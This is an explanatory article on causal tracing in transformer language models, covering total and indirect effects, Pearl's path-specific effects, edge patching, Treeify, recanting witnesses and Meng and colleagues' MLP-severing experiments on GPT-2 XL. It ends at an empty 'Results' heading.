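# Path-specific effects in causal tracing of transformers, and what they add to total and indirect effects

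## Causal tracing: total and indirect effects

Causal tracing is a technique for finding which of a language model's internal activations a prediction depends on. The experimenter runs the model on an intact prompt and on a damaged one, copies activations from one run into the other (patching), and measures how much the output changes. "Activation patching" and "interchange intervention" are other names for much the same procedure. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, advise against the name "causal tracing" because some researchers use it for one specific way of damaging the prompt and others use it for the method in general.

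Given the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, should continue with "Seattle". The model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and this prompt has seven: "The", "Space", "Need", "le", "is", "in" and "downtown". Each of the model's 48 layers produces one vector per token, so this prompt produces 336 intermediate vectors. Presumably only some of them carry the information that makes "Seattle" the likely next word. Causal tracing is a way to find which layers and tokens those vectors belong to.

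### The transformer as a grid

A transformer, the architecture behind GPT-2 and most language models since, turns each token into a vector, its embedding, and then revises that vector layer by layer. The hidden state $h_i^{(l)}$ is the vector at token position $i$ after layer $l$. The hidden states form a grid, with tokens along one side and layers along the other. The model computes its prediction from only the last layer's hidden state at the last token.

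Each layer adds two contributions to the state it receives:

$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

The contribution $a_i^{(l)}$ comes from attention:

$$a_i^{(l)} = \mathrm{attn}^{(l)}\left(h_j^{(l-1)} \text{ for all } j \le i\right)$$

Attention takes the states at position $i$ and at all earlier positions, weighs them, and writes a mixture of what it finds into position $i$. Several attention heads do this side by side in every layer, each with weights of its own; GPT-2 XL has 25 per layer. The other contribution, $m_i^{(l)}$, comes from the MLP, a small feed-forward network:

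$$m_i^{(l)} = W_2\, \sigma\left(W_1\, \gamma(u_i)\right), \qquad u_i = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)}$$

Here $u_i$ is the old state plus what attention has just added, $W_1$ and $W_2$ are learned matrices (each layer has its own pair), $\gamma$ rescales the vector, and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function applied to each number separately. The MLP's formula takes input only from position $i$, so attention is the only module that moves information between positions, and it does so only from earlier tokens to later ones. Whatever the model computes about the Space Needle at the token "le" can affect the answer only if some attention head later carries it towards "downtown", the position from which the model predicts.

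The remaining term in the update equation, $h_i^{(l-1)}$, is the old state, which the layer passes on unchanged. A hidden state is therefore a running sum of the embedding and everything that attention and MLPs have added at that position so far. Researchers call this sum the residual stream, and *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) is the usual reference for this view of the transformer. This matters a great deal for tracing, because a later layer can directly read what any earlier layer wrote into the stream, unless something else has cancelled it.

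These equations define a causal graph, with an arrow from each quantity to every quantity whose formula contains it. The arrows never form a loop, because they all lead from earlier layers to later ones or, within a layer, from attention to the MLP and on to the new state. The transformer's program specifies these arrows exactly, whereas the arrows in an epidemiological graph are hypotheses that may be wrong. An experimenter can also overwrite any node in the transformer and rerun everything after it.

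### Three runs of the model

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known form of causal tracing, which compares three runs of a model.

In the clean run, the model processes the intact prompt. The experimenter records all the hidden states and the probability $P[o]$ that the model assigns to the correct answer $o$, here "Seattle".

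The corrupted run uses the same prompt, but right after the embedding step the experimenter adds random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens, "The", "Space", "Need" and "le". The embeddings of "is", "in" and "downtown" stay intact, but attention spreads the effects of the noise to the states above them. The model loses some of the information about which building the sentence concerns, and the probability of "Seattle" falls to a lower value, $P_*[o]$.

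The third run, corrupted with restoration, again starts from the noisy embeddings. The experimenter then overwrites the hidden state at one token $i$ and one layer $l$ with its clean value from the first run. The rest of the computation runs without further intervention, so later modules work with one clean state and many corrupted ones. $P_{*,\,\mathrm{clean}\,h_i^{(l)}}[o]$ denotes the probability of the correct answer in this run.

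Two differences follow. The total effect is the harm that the corruption does,

$$\mathrm{TE} = P[o] - P_*[o]$$

and the indirect effect of a state is the amount of that harm which restoring the state undoes:

$$\mathrm{IE} = P_{*,\,\mathrm{clean}\,h_i^{(l)}}[o] - P_*[o]$$

Suppose "Seattle" has a probability of 60% in the clean run, 10% in the corrupted run and 35% in the third run, which restores one state. The total effect is then 50 percentage points, and the indirect effect of that state is 25. Repeating the third run for every cell of the grid gives a map of indirect effects for the prompt, and averaging the maps over many prompts gives the average indirect effect of each location.

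Causal tracing needs a sufficiently large total effect, because otherwise there is nothing to restore. In *Editing Common Sense in Transformers*, Gupta, Mondal and colleagues (2023) traced how GPT-2 Large and GPT-2 XL judge whether statements such as "soil absorbs oil" are plausible. Without further training, the models did poorly on the task and the traces had no pattern. After the models were fine-tuned on the task, clear effects appeared at the subject, verb and object. A trace with no pattern may therefore mean only that the model could not do the task.

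### Mediators, and two directions of patching

The third run resembles an example from medicine. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) considers a drug that gives some patients a headache. Patients with a headache tend to take aspirin, which has its own effect on the disease. To measure how much of the drug's total effect comes through the aspirin, Pearl withholds the drug and gives each patient the amount of aspirin they would have taken under treatment. Any change in the disease is then due to the aspirin that the drug would have led them to take. Holding variables constant would not isolate this effect, because no variable can be fixed to block the direct route from drug to disease. In a language model, the prompt corresponds to the drug, a hidden state to the aspirin, and the probability of the answer to the patient's health. In causal inference, the aspirin and the hidden state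 are called mediators.

This quantity is hard to measure in real patients. Finding out how much aspirin an untreated patient would have taken under treatment requires treating the patient, who is then no longer untreated. Pearl spends much of the paper on the assumptions under which one can still estimate the effect. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* that these assumptions are unnecessary for neural networks, since the same model can process the same sentence under any number of interventions.

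Vig and colleagues applied the analysis to transformer language models two years before the Space Needle experiments, to study gender bias. In their worked example, the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4% after "The nurse said that", a ratio of "he" to "she" of about 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the ratio rose to 13.1. They measured effects as proportional changes because the raw probabilities varied widely between sentences, so the total effect was 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. To measure a neuron's indirect effect, they kept "nurse" in the prompt and gave the neuron the value it has when the word is "man". They did the same with attention heads, using sentences in which a pronoun could refer to either of two people. In GPT-2 small, intervening on 10 heads matched the effect of intervening on all 144.

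A compact notation covers all these experiments. Let $a$ be the clean input, $a'$ the corrupted input and $M$ the component under study. $M(a)$ is the component's value on the clean input, and $Y(a', M(a))$ is the output when the model runs on the corrupted input while $M$ has its clean value. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) explains the medical version, $Y(1, M_0)$, as the outcome for someone who receives the treatment but whose mediator has the value natural to the untreated state. Two inputs and one component allow four combinations:

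| Output | Input | Component $M$ | Run |
|---|---|---|---|
| $Y(a)$ | clean | clean | clean run |
| $Y(a')$ | corrupted | corrupted | corrupted run |
| $Y(a', M(a))$ | corrupted | clean | denoising |
| $Y(a, M(a'))$ | clean | corrupted | noising |

The restored run of Meng and colleagues is the third of these. It is an example of denoising, in which the experimenter patches clean activations into the corrupted run and measures how much the output changes, $Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a')$. In noising, the experimenter patches corrupted activations into the clean run and measures how much the output falls, $Y(a) - Y(a, M(a'))$. In Heimersheim and Nanda's terms, denoising tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore a behaviour, and noising tests whether the activation is necessary to maintain the behaviour.

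Denoising and noising give the same answer in a linear model, but they can give different answers in a nonlinear one. Heimersheim and Nanda show this with a toy circuit. Suppose that component C is active only if A and B both are, and that the corruption switches off both A and B. Denoising A alone then has no effect, because B is still off. Noising A alone, with B intact, switches C off and yields the full effect. Now let C be active if either A or B is. Denoising A restores C completely, while noising A has no effect, because B keeps C active. A researcher who patches one component at a time, and only in one direction, will miss A and B in one of these two circuits.

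Statisticians disagree about which of the two differences to call the "natural indirect effect". Pearl's definition corresponds to denoising. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) follow another convention, under which noising gives the natural indirect effect and denoising gives the "pure" indirect effect. They chose it because noising has become more common in work on transformers. Here, "indirect effect" follows Pearl and Meng and means the denoising quantity, unless the text specifies noising.

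### What tracing found in GPT-2 XL

In 2022, Meng and colleagues published the figures that made causal tracing well known. They had GPT-2 XL complete statements of fact, kept the texts in which the model named the correct object before any other capitalised word, and randomly selected 1,000 of them. They cut each text off just before the answer to make a prompt. In the clean runs, the right answer had an average probability of 27.0%. An answer the model "knows" can have a probability this low because the probability is spread over the whole vocabulary, including many harmless ways of continuing the sentence.

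For the corrupted runs, they used Gaussian noise with three times the standard deviation of the model's token embeddings. This choice affects the results. They ran each prompt with ten samples of noise, and the average probability of the right answer fell to 8.47%. They report an average total effect of 18.6 percentage points of probability, the unit used for all effects below.

Restoring a single hidden state recovered up to 8.7 of these points on average. The best state was at layer 15 of 48 (counting from zero), at the last token of the subject, the "le" of "Needle" in the example. A second group of strong states was in the final layers at the last token of the prompt. Meng and colleagues call the two groups the early site and the late site. The late site had to appear, because the model computes its answer from the final-layer state at the last token, so restoring that state restores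 the whole clean prediction regardless of the earlier states. The early site was the discovery, because nothing in the architecture requires one vector in the middle of the network, several tokens before the prediction, to recover nearly half of the loss caused by the noise.

The exact size of that recovery is uncertain. An appendix to the same paper gives an average probability of 15.0% after restoring a single state at about layer 15, only 6.5 points above the corrupted run. The appendix also gives 15.0% for the best restoration of MLP outputs, which matches the main text, so the figure for single states may be an error. The early site's effect is between a third and a half of the total, depending on whether the appendix or the main text is right, and the peak is large in both cases.

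Averages also hide a lot of variation between prompts. When Meng and colleagues picked the most effective state at the last subject token separately for each prompt, the average probability after restoration was 19.5%, well above what any fixed layer achieves. The last subject token does not always matter most. For "Windows Media Player", the decisive states were at "Windows", and for "Mitsubishi Electric", the word "Electric" made no difference to the model's recall of the headquarters in Tokyo.

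A hidden state is a sum of many contributions, so Meng and colleagues next tested whether attention or the MLPs had supplied the useful part. They restored the outputs $m_i^{(l)}$ or $a_i^{(l)}$ instead of the full state. Restoring a single output of either kind had almost no effect. The update equation suggests why. Restoring the state at layer 15 brings back everything accumulated at that position up to that layer, whereas restoring one MLP output brings back a single term of the sum and leaves the rest corrupted. If many layers each contribute a little, no single term will have much effect. They therefore restored the outputs of ten neighbouring layers at once, from four layers before the chosen one to five after it.

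With these windows, the average indirect effect of the MLPs at the last subject token peaked at 6.6 points, in a window centred on layer 17. The peak for attention at the same token was 1.6 points. Attention mattered more at the last token of the prompt, where its best window, centred on layer 32, raised the probability of the right answer to 16.5%. Meng and colleagues concluded that the MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about the subject once the model has processed the whole name, and that attention in higher layers then copies the result to the position of the prediction.

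Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, repeated the MLP experiment on GPT-2 XL and compared the effect of patching a window of layers together with the sum of the effects of patching each layer alone. For windows of three, five and ten layers, the joint effect at the peak was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the sum. Patching single layers gave only a weak peak near layer 15. They suggest two reasons for the difference. A window keeps corrupted information from flowing through the layers inside it, which a single patch cannot do, and several layers may together carry out a computation that none can do alone. The 6.6 points are therefore a joint effect of ten MLPs, and dividing them by ten would not give the effect of one. They also can't be compared directly with the 8.7 points for a single state, which come from a different kind of patch.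 For the attention heads in Vig and colleagues' study, by contrast, the sum of the separate effects stayed within about 11% of the joint effect.

The broad pattern reappeared in larger models. Meng and colleagues traced GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and GPT-NeoX (20 billion) and again found an early site at the last subject token, where MLPs accounted for a large share of the effect, but attention in the first layers mattered more than in GPT-2 XL. All of these models are small by present standards.

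### One number for many routes

Indirect effects at different locations can overlap, so a map of them doesn't show how the total effect is divided among locations. At the late site, the last state at the last token has an indirect effect equal to the total effect, which would leave nothing for the early site if the effects were shares. The two sites overlap because the information recovered at the early site has to pass through the late site to reach the output. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that this happens with denoising in general. The clean activation of a component in a late layer was computed from clean versions of everything before it, so patching it also restores the work of earlier components.

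The effect downstream of the patch is similarly ambiguous. Restoring the state over "le" at layer 15 changes the input to every later module that reads from that position, directly or through other modules. The MLPs from layer 16 onwards may process the clean state first and add what they retrieve to the residual stream, and attention may then move it to "downtown". Alternatively, the model may have finished processing the subject by layer 15, so that an attention head copies the state across unchanged. The information may also pass through "is" or "in" on the way. Even at one position and without attention, information can pass each layer either through the MLP or directly along the residual stream, which gives 1,024 possible paths over ten layers.

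The indirect effect is the same 8.7 points in all these cases. It is the output's total gain when every route from the patched state is open at once, and a gain of 8 points could just as well come from one route that adds 11 and another that subtracts 3. Meng and colleagues, however, draw a conclusion about a particular route, which runs from the subject through the middle-layer MLPs and then by attention to the end of the prompt. Separate maps for MLPs and attention are compatible with that account, but neither measures whether the effect of the state at layer 15 depends on the MLPs that come after it.

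## What a path-specific effect is

A path-specific effect is how much the output changes when a change in the input can travel only along chosen routes. The idea is older than its use on language models. Weinberger's *Path-Specific Effects* explains it with a standard philosophical example about birth control pills. The pill produces a chemical in the blood that promotes thrombosis, but it also prevents pregnancy, which itself promotes thrombosis. The pill therefore raises the risk by one route and lowers it by another. A trial that compares women who take the pill with women who don't measures only the net effect, which could be close to zero even if the effect along each route is strong. Weinberger defines the effect along one route as, roughly, how much the pill would change the risk if only that route transmitted the change.

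Pearl argues that the chemical's effect is worth measuring separately because it reflects a stable biological relationship, so it should carry over from one population to another. The pill's total effect depends on how likely the women are to become pregnant, and hence on marital status and many other factors. An indirect effect in a language model, such as the 8.7 points at the early site of GPT-2 XL, is also a net result over many routes.

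### Open and closed edges

Pearl formally defined path-specific effects in 2001 for any system of equations whose causal graph has no loops. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, adopted his definition and worked out when data can determine such an effect. The definition is stated in terms of edges, which in a transformer run from each component to every component that reads its output.

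The experimenter chooses a set of edges, $g$, and treats these edges as open and all others as closed. An open edge passes on whatever value the node at its start now has. A closed edge passes on the value which that node had in the corrupted run, its baseline value. The computation then has three steps:

1. Run the model on the corrupted input $a'$ and store the value of every node.
2. Set the input to its clean value $a$ and recompute the nodes in order, from input to output. Each node uses current values for the parents it reads through open edges and stored values for the parents it reads through closed ones.
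3. Subtract the output of the corrupted run from the new output.

In symbols, let the function $f_V$ compute node $V$ from its parents, and let $P$ stand for the parents on open edges and $Q$ for those on closed edges. With a superscript $g$ for the recomputed values,

$$V^g = f_V\left(P^g,\ Q(a')\right), \qquad \mathrm{PSE}_g = Y^g - Y(a')$$

The path-specific effect equals the total effect when every edge is open and zero when every edge is closed. Pearl describes it as the total effect in a modified model, where constants replace the inputs that arrive through closed edges. Each constant is the value its node has on the corrupted input, so the modified model gives the same output as the original on that input.

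Pearl's own example has four variables. $X$ feeds $Z$ and $W$, $Z$ feeds $W$ and $Y$, and $W$ feeds $Y$. Suppose the route of interest is $X \to Z \to W \to Y$. Holding $Z$ or $W$ constant would not isolate it, since both must vary for the change to get through. The modified model instead selects which inputs each equation receives:

$$z = f_Z(a), \qquad w = f_W(z, a'), \qquad y = f_Y(Z(a'), w)$$

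We compute $W$ from the new value of $Z$ and the old value of $X$, then compute $Y$ from the new value of $W$ and the old value of $Z$. So the same calculation uses two values of $Z$, the new one for $W$ and the old one for $Y$.

Pearl argues that closing an edge corresponds to real decisions that fixing a variable cannot express. A drug manufacturer who eliminates a side effect such as headache removes only the drug's influence on headaches. Patients still get headaches for other reasons, and fixing the headache variable at zero would remove those as well. Similarly, a law that stops employers from learning an applicant's gender closes the edge from gender to hiring. Gender may still affect hiring through qualifications, and a policy maker would want to predict the size of that remaining effect.

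Closed edges carry baseline values, and holding them at other constants can give quite different results. Pearl imagines a patient who takes aspirin only when treated with a drug, and for whom the drug works only in combination with aspirin. The drug has no direct effect if the patient's aspirin stays at its untreated level, which is none, but it does have one if the patient gets aspirin regardless of treatment. Pearl calls the first direct effect natural and the second controlled. Path-specific effects extend the natural kind, so their values depend on which input serves as the baseline.

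### Direct and indirect effects as special cases

For any component $M$, the experimenter can open all the edges on paths through $M$ and close the rest. $M$ then takes its clean value, and everything that reaches the output without passing through $M$ keeps its corrupted value. The output is $Y(a', M(a))$, as in denoising, so the indirect effect is a path-specific effect.

Alternatively, the experimenter can close only the edges that leave $M$ and open all the others. The clean input then acts on the output by every route except those through $M$. The result is the direct effect with respect to $M$:

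$$Y(a, M(a')) - Y(a')$$

"Direct" here means only that the routes avoid $M$. They may pass through hundreds of other components.

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues prove both identities for transformers and list the edges involved. An attention head's bypass consists of the old residual state and the outputs of the other heads in its layer, which are added to the head's own output in the residual stream. An MLP's bypass is the state that flows past it unchanged. Closing the bypass edges at a component's layer and opening every other edge gives exactly the denoising effect, and closing only the component's own edge into the stream gives the direct effect.

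### Two networks with the same indirect effect

A small network is enough to show what an indirect effect can hide. It takes a number $x$ and has two layer functions, $f_0$ and $f_1$, with a skip connection around each:

$$A = x + f_0(x), \qquad Y = A + f_1(A)$$

$A$ corresponds to the residual stream after the first layer. Let the clean input be $x = 2$ and the corrupted input $x = 0$, and consider two versions of the network:

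| | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| $f_0(x)$ | $x$ | $3x$ |
| $f_1(A)$ | $A^2$ | $6\max(0, A-6)$ |
| Clean run | $A=4$, $Y=4+16=20$ | $A=8$, $Y=8+12=20$ |
| Corrupted run | $A=0$, $Y=0$ | $A=0$, $Y=0$ |
| $f_0$ restored | $A=2$, $Y=2+4=6$ | $A=6$, $Y=6+0=6$ |
| Total effect | 20 | 20 |
| Indirect effect through $f_0$ | 6 | 6 |
| Direct route from $f_0$ to the output | 2 | 6 |
| Route from $f_0$ through $f_1$ | 4 | 0 |

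Causal tracing of $f_0$ gives a total effect of 20 and an indirect effect of 6 for both networks. But the change in $f_0$ can reach the output by two routes, along the skip connection around $f_1$ or through $f_1$, where it changes what $f_1$ adds.

To measure the direct route, we keep $x$ at 0 on its own skip connection, restore $f_0$ to its clean value, and pass the new $A$ to the output while $f_1$ still receives the old one, which is 0. The output is $2 + f_1(0) = 2$ in network 1 and $6 + f_1(0) = 6$ in network 2. To measure the route through $f_1$, we pass the new $A$ to $f_1$ and keep the old one on the skip connection to the output. The output is then $0 + f_1(2) = 4$ in network 1 and $0 + f_1(6) = 0$ in network 2. The route through $f_1$ therefore carries two thirds of the indirect effect in network 1 and none of it in network 2.

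Patching more components one at a time would not show which route $f_0$ acts through. Restoring the output of $f_1$ in the corrupted run gives an indirect effect of 16 in network 1 and 12 in network 2. In network 2, the effect of $f_0$ through $f_1$ is zero, but a researcher who studied only that network would see large effects at both components and might well conclude that $f_0$ passes its information to $f_1$. Noising $f_0$ gives an effect of 14 in network 1 and 18 in network 2, which shows that the networks differ but does not identify the route in either.

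The effects of the two routes add up to the indirect effect here because the last step of the network is a sum. The effects of all four routes from $x$ to $Y$ add up to only 12 in network 1 and 8 in network 2, not 20, because $f_1$ is a nonlinear function of the combined input from $x$ and $f_0$.

Network 2 also shows how much the choice of baseline matters. Its $f_1$ does nothing until $A$ exceeds 6, and restoring $f_0$ alone in the corrupted run brings $A$ to exactly 6. If we instead start from the clean run and send the corrupted input only along the route from $f_0$ through $f_1$, then $f_1$ receives $A = 2$ instead of 8. The output falls from 20 to 8, as it does in Network 1. The route through $f_1$ therefore has an effect of 12 in both networks when the clean run is the baseline, but when the corrupted run is the baseline, its effect is 4 in Network 1 and 0 in Network 2.

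Holding $f_0$ at a constant other than its baseline value would also change the direct effect. In network 2, raising $x$ from 0 to 2 with $f_0$ held at its corrupted value of 0 raises the output by 2, which is Pearl's natural direct effect. With $f_0$ held at 6, the same change in $x$ takes $A$ from 6 to 8, past the threshold, and raises the output by 14, which is Pearl's controlled direct effect.

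### Patching nodes and patching edges

Patching a node gives all its readers the new value. Patching an edge gives the new value to one reader, while the others keep the old one. Restoring $f_0$ as a node changes $A$ for both $f_1$ and the output. To patch only the connection from $f_0$ to $f_1$, the experimenter makes a copy of $A$ for $f_1$ in which the term from $f_0$ is new:

$$A_{\text{for } f_1} = A(a') - f_0(a') + f_0(a)$$

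The output still receives the old $A$. The same arithmetic works in a transformer because the residual stream is a sum. An experimenter can take the corrupted stream at some later layer, replace one head's contribution, and give the edited copy to a single attention head or MLP. Editing the shared stream would patch a node instead of a single path, because every later component reads from that stream.

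*Causal Abstraction* (2023) describes this kind of intervention in two stages. First, the experimenter gives the senders their new values, freezes chosen components at their baseline values, and computes what each receiver would produce. The experimenter then returns to the baseline run and replaces only the receivers' values with the computed ones. The senders are back at their baseline values, so their change affects the rest of the network only through the receivers. This procedure is the basis of path patching, which researchers use to test hypotheses about the routes inside a model.

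Some routes can be closed without any copying, by freezing whole components. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, patch a set of components $M$ while they pin a set of later components, $W$, to their values on the input from which the run starts. In the denoising direction, this gives

$$Y(a', M(a), W(a')) - Y(a')$$

With $M = f_0$ and $W = f_1$, the result is the direct route's effect, which is 2 in network 1 and 6 in network 2. Pinning a component closes every route through it at once, so it is a simple way to find out how much of an effect depends on that component's response. Pinning is less flexible than patching edges because it cannot isolate the route through $f_1$. The skip connection between $A$ and the output has no component on it to pin.

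### One copy of the input for each path

*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) describes a general way to separate all the paths in a network, called Treeify because it turns the computation graph into a tree. When a node feeds into more than one other node, Treeify copies it and everything that feeds into it, so that each of those other nodes has its own copy. Repeating this until no node feeds into more than one other leaves exactly one copy of the input for each path.

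Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues illustrate it on a network of the same form as the two above. $A$ has two readers, the output and $f_1$, so it needs two copies. Each copy of $A$ reads $x$ both directly and through $f_0$, so $x$ needs four:

$$G_T(x_0, x_1, x_2, x_3) = f_1\left(f_0(x_3) + x_2\right) + f_0(x_1) + x_0$$

If all four copies have the same value, $G_T$ gives the output of the original network. To compute a path-specific effect from the corrupted baseline, the experimenter gives the clean value to the copies at the start of the chosen paths and the corrupted value to the others. Since the corrupted output is 0 in both networks, the value of $G_T$ is itself the effect:

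| Chosen paths | $G_T$ | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $f_0$, then directly to the output | $G_T(0,2,0,0)$ | 2 | 6 |
| $f_0$, then $f_1$ | $G_T(0,0,0,2)$ | 4 | 0 |
| All paths through $f_0$ | $G_T(0,2,0,2)$ | 6 | 6 |
| All paths that avoid $f_0$ | $G_T(2,0,2,0)$ | 6 | 2 |
| All paths | $G_T(2,2,2,2)$ | 20 | 20 |

The tree also allows combinations of open paths that no choice of edges in the original graph can produce. Suppose an experimenter wants to open the path through only $f_0$ and the path through only $f_1$, but not the other two. Together, these two paths use every edge in the original graph, so opening their edges would open all four paths. In the tree, each path has its own copy of the input, so the experimenter can compute $G_T(0,2,2,0)$.

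Building the whole tree is infeasible for a large model because the number of paths grows exponentially with depth. It is also unnecessary, because many branches perform the same calculation on the same input, so a program can compute each distinct result once and store it. This works only if the closed paths all receive the same corrupted input. One could instead draw a different corrupted input for each path, but Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues advise against this, partly because it requires more computation.

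Suppose three modules compute the same function and a later node averages their outputs. If all three receive the same corrupted input, the average is a value the model produces for that input. If they receive three different inputs, the average may be a value the model never produces, and later layers may respond to it in unusual ways. Or suppose $f_0(x)$ is close to $-x$ on the inputs under study, so that the layer erases what the skip connection carries. Each path looks important on its own, but the two cancel only if they receive the same input.

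Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues keep the original input on the paths they believe to be important and feed a different input to the rest. This produces the same output as Pearl's modified model when the original input is the baseline and $g$ contains the paths they believe to be unimportant.

### The recanting witness

Path-specific effects are often impossible to measure in medicine and the social sciences, even with unlimited data. Avin and colleagues explain why with a simplified model of AZT, a harsh drug for AIDS. In this model, AZT can cause pneumonia, which patients treat with antibiotics, and headaches, which they treat with painkillers. All of these except headaches affect survival directly.

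A researcher who suspects that AZT and antibiotics are a bad combination might ask how AZT would affect survival if patients took only the antibiotics they would have taken without it. To answer this, the researcher would close the edge from antibiotics to survival and leave the other edges open. The amount of antibiotics must then reflect whether a patient would have had pneumonia without AZT. But pneumonia also affects survival directly, and for that edge the calculation must use the patient's pneumonia status with AZT. It therefore needs both values for the same patient, and we can observe only one of them.

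Avin and colleagues call a variable other than the original cause a recanting witness, after a witness who changes their story, if an open path leads to it from the cause and both an open path and a closed one lead from it to the outcome. They prove that experiments cannot in general identify an effect with a recanting witness, whichever variables the researcher randomises. Without a recanting witness, experiments can identify the effect, provided that no two variables in the model share a hidden cause.

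Their proof constructs two models that agree in every possible experiment but differ in the path-specific effect. A treatment influences a variable $R$, which is either 0 or 1, and there are three equally common types of individual:

| Type | Model 1: $R$ untreated → treated | Model 2: $R$ untreated → treated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| 2 | 1 → 0 | 1 → 0 |
| 3 | 1 → 0 | 0 → 0 |

In both models, $R$ is 1 for two thirds of untreated individuals and one third of treated ones, so no trial can distinguish the models. But the treatment changes $R$ for everybody in model 1 and for only a third of people in model 2. Suppose $R$ affects the outcome by two routes. The outcome is 1 if either route carries a 1, and otherwise a fair coin flip determines it. If one route carries the treated value of $R$ and the other the untreated value, the outcome in model 1 is always 1, because one of the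 two values is always 1. In model 2, both values are 0 for people of type 3, so their outcome depends on the coin, and the probability of a 1 across the whole population is 5/6.

Not every path-specific effect has this problem. The same question about painkillers avoids it, because in this model headaches affect survival only through painkillers. Closing the edge from painkillers to survival therefore has the same effect as closing the edge from AZT to headaches, and no variable needs two values. Avin and colleagues show that, whenever there is no recanting witness, the closed edges can be moved back in this way until they all start at the original cause. Linear models also avoid the problem, because the effect along a path is the product of the coefficients on its edges and doesn't depend on how the two values of $R$ are related in one individual.

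Malinsky, Shpitser and Richardson (2019), in *A Potential Outcomes Calculus for Identifying Conditional Path-Specific Effects*, point out that the do-calculus, the usual rules for deriving the effects of interventions from data, does not apply to these nested counterfactuals, and propose their own calculus. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) develops a theory of mediation that avoids counterfactuals in which one person is in two conditions at once, so that future randomised trials could test its claims. Under a standard class of causal models, this theory remains closely tied to the older one except where there is a recanting witness.

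Transformers have many recanting witnesses because, as Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues point out, the state that a component reads from the residual stream also flows past it to later layers. In the two small networks, $A$ is a recanting witness for either route from $f_0$ taken alone, since $f_1$ and the output both read $A$ and only one of them should receive the change. The indirect effect through $f_0$ as a whole has no recanting witness, because $f_0$ reads the input directly.

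This effect could not be identified in patients, but it can always be identified in a neural network, because an experimenter can rerun the network at will and no hidden causes vary between runs. Mueller's *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) calls a neural network a complete causal graph for this reason. The calculation requires two values of $A$, which are 0 and 2 in network 1, and 0 and 6 in network 2. An experimenter can compute both and pass each to a different reader.

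It is less clear what the effect means. Isolating the route through $f_1$ in network 1 makes $f_1$ read $A = 2$ while the skip connection carries $A = 0$. In this network $A$ is always $2x$, so $f_1$ receives the value for $x = 1$ and the output receives the value for $x = 0$. No single input produces this combination, and neither value comes from the clean input, $x = 2$. Ordinary denoising also creates a mixed state, with $x$ at 0 and $f_0$ at its clean value, but all later components still read the same $A$, whereas patching an edge makes them read different values.

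Pearl's policy examples largely avoid this difficulty because someone might actually bring about the mixed state, such as a drug without the side effect or an employer who doesn't know an applicant's gender. In a language model, the mixed state usually exists only because an experimenter created it. A path-specific effect is still a fact about the network's equations, and as such it needs no further justification, but researchers normally want to know how the model handles ordinary prompts. The effect is evidence about that only if the components respond to the mixed state much as they do in a normal run.

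In network 2 they do not. The route from $f_0$ through $f_1$ has zero effect when measured from the corrupted baseline, because $f_1$ stays at its threshold. In the clean run, $f_1$ is above its threshold and supplies 12 of the 20 points, but it would supply none without the contribution of $f_0$. The zero correctly describes what restoring $f_0$ does through $f_1$ when everything else is corrupted, but it does not imply that $f_1$ is independent of $f_0$ in the clean run. Real transformers contain many such nonlinearities, and experiments are needed to find out how often mixed states make them behave unusually.

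## Disabling MLP or attention modules during causal tracing

Meng and colleagues repeated the trace with the MLPs above the restored state disconnected, to test whether the state's effect depends on them. They called this severing and described it as a way to probe path-specific effects in Pearl's sense.

### The severing procedure

The experimenter picks a token $i$, usually the last token of the subject, and a layer $l$. The measurement then has five steps:

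1. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and store the output of every MLP at token $i$.
2. Start the corrupted run again and overwrite the state at token $i$ and layer $l$ with its clean value.
3. In every layer after $l$, add the stored MLP output at token $i$ instead of letting the MLP respond to the new state.
4. Compute everything else as usual, including all modules at other tokens, and record the probability of the right answer.
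5. Subtract the probability from the corrupted run, which gives the severed effect, and compare it with the ordinary indirect effect of the same state.

With a tilde for values that the model recomputes in the severed run, the state at token $i$ after a later layer $k$ is

$$\tilde h_i^{(k)} = h_i^{(l)}(a) + \sum_{r=l+1}^{k} \tilde a_i^{(r)} + \sum_{r=l+1}^{k} m_i^{(r)}(a')$$

The first term has its clean value, and the attention outputs respond to it, but the MLP outputs do not. MLPs up to layer $l$ do not need to be frozen, because restoring the state overwrites what they contributed to it. In the notation for pinned components, the severed effect is $Y(a', M(a), W(a')) - Y(a')$, where $M$ is the restored state and $W$ is the set of MLPs at token $i$ above layer $l$. Freezing $f_1$ in the two small networks was the same kind of experiment.

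Meng and colleagues also severed attention instead of the MLPs. For a clean state restored at "le", the three traces treat the later layers as follows:

| Modules after layer $l$ | Ordinary trace | MLPs severed | Attention severed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLPs at "le" | respond | frozen | respond |
| Attention writing into "le" | responds | responds | frozen |
| MLPs at "is", "in" and "downtown" | respond | respond | respond |
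| Attention writing into "is", "in" and "downtown" | responds | responds | responds |

Severing the MLPs at "le" therefore leaves the MLPs at other tokens running. The clean state can still move up the residual stream at "le" and change what attention writes there, and attention can carry it from any layer to later tokens, where MLPs process it as usual. The severed effect covers all paths that avoid the MLPs at "le". Suppose a model copied the building's name to "downtown" and used the MLPs there to look up the city. Severing its MLPs at "le" would remove almost none of the effect, even though the model relied on MLPs for the lookup.

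Severing attention at "le" stops the clean state from changing the attention output at "le". Later tokens can still attend to "le", which is the only way the state can affect the prediction.

### Results in GPT-2 XL

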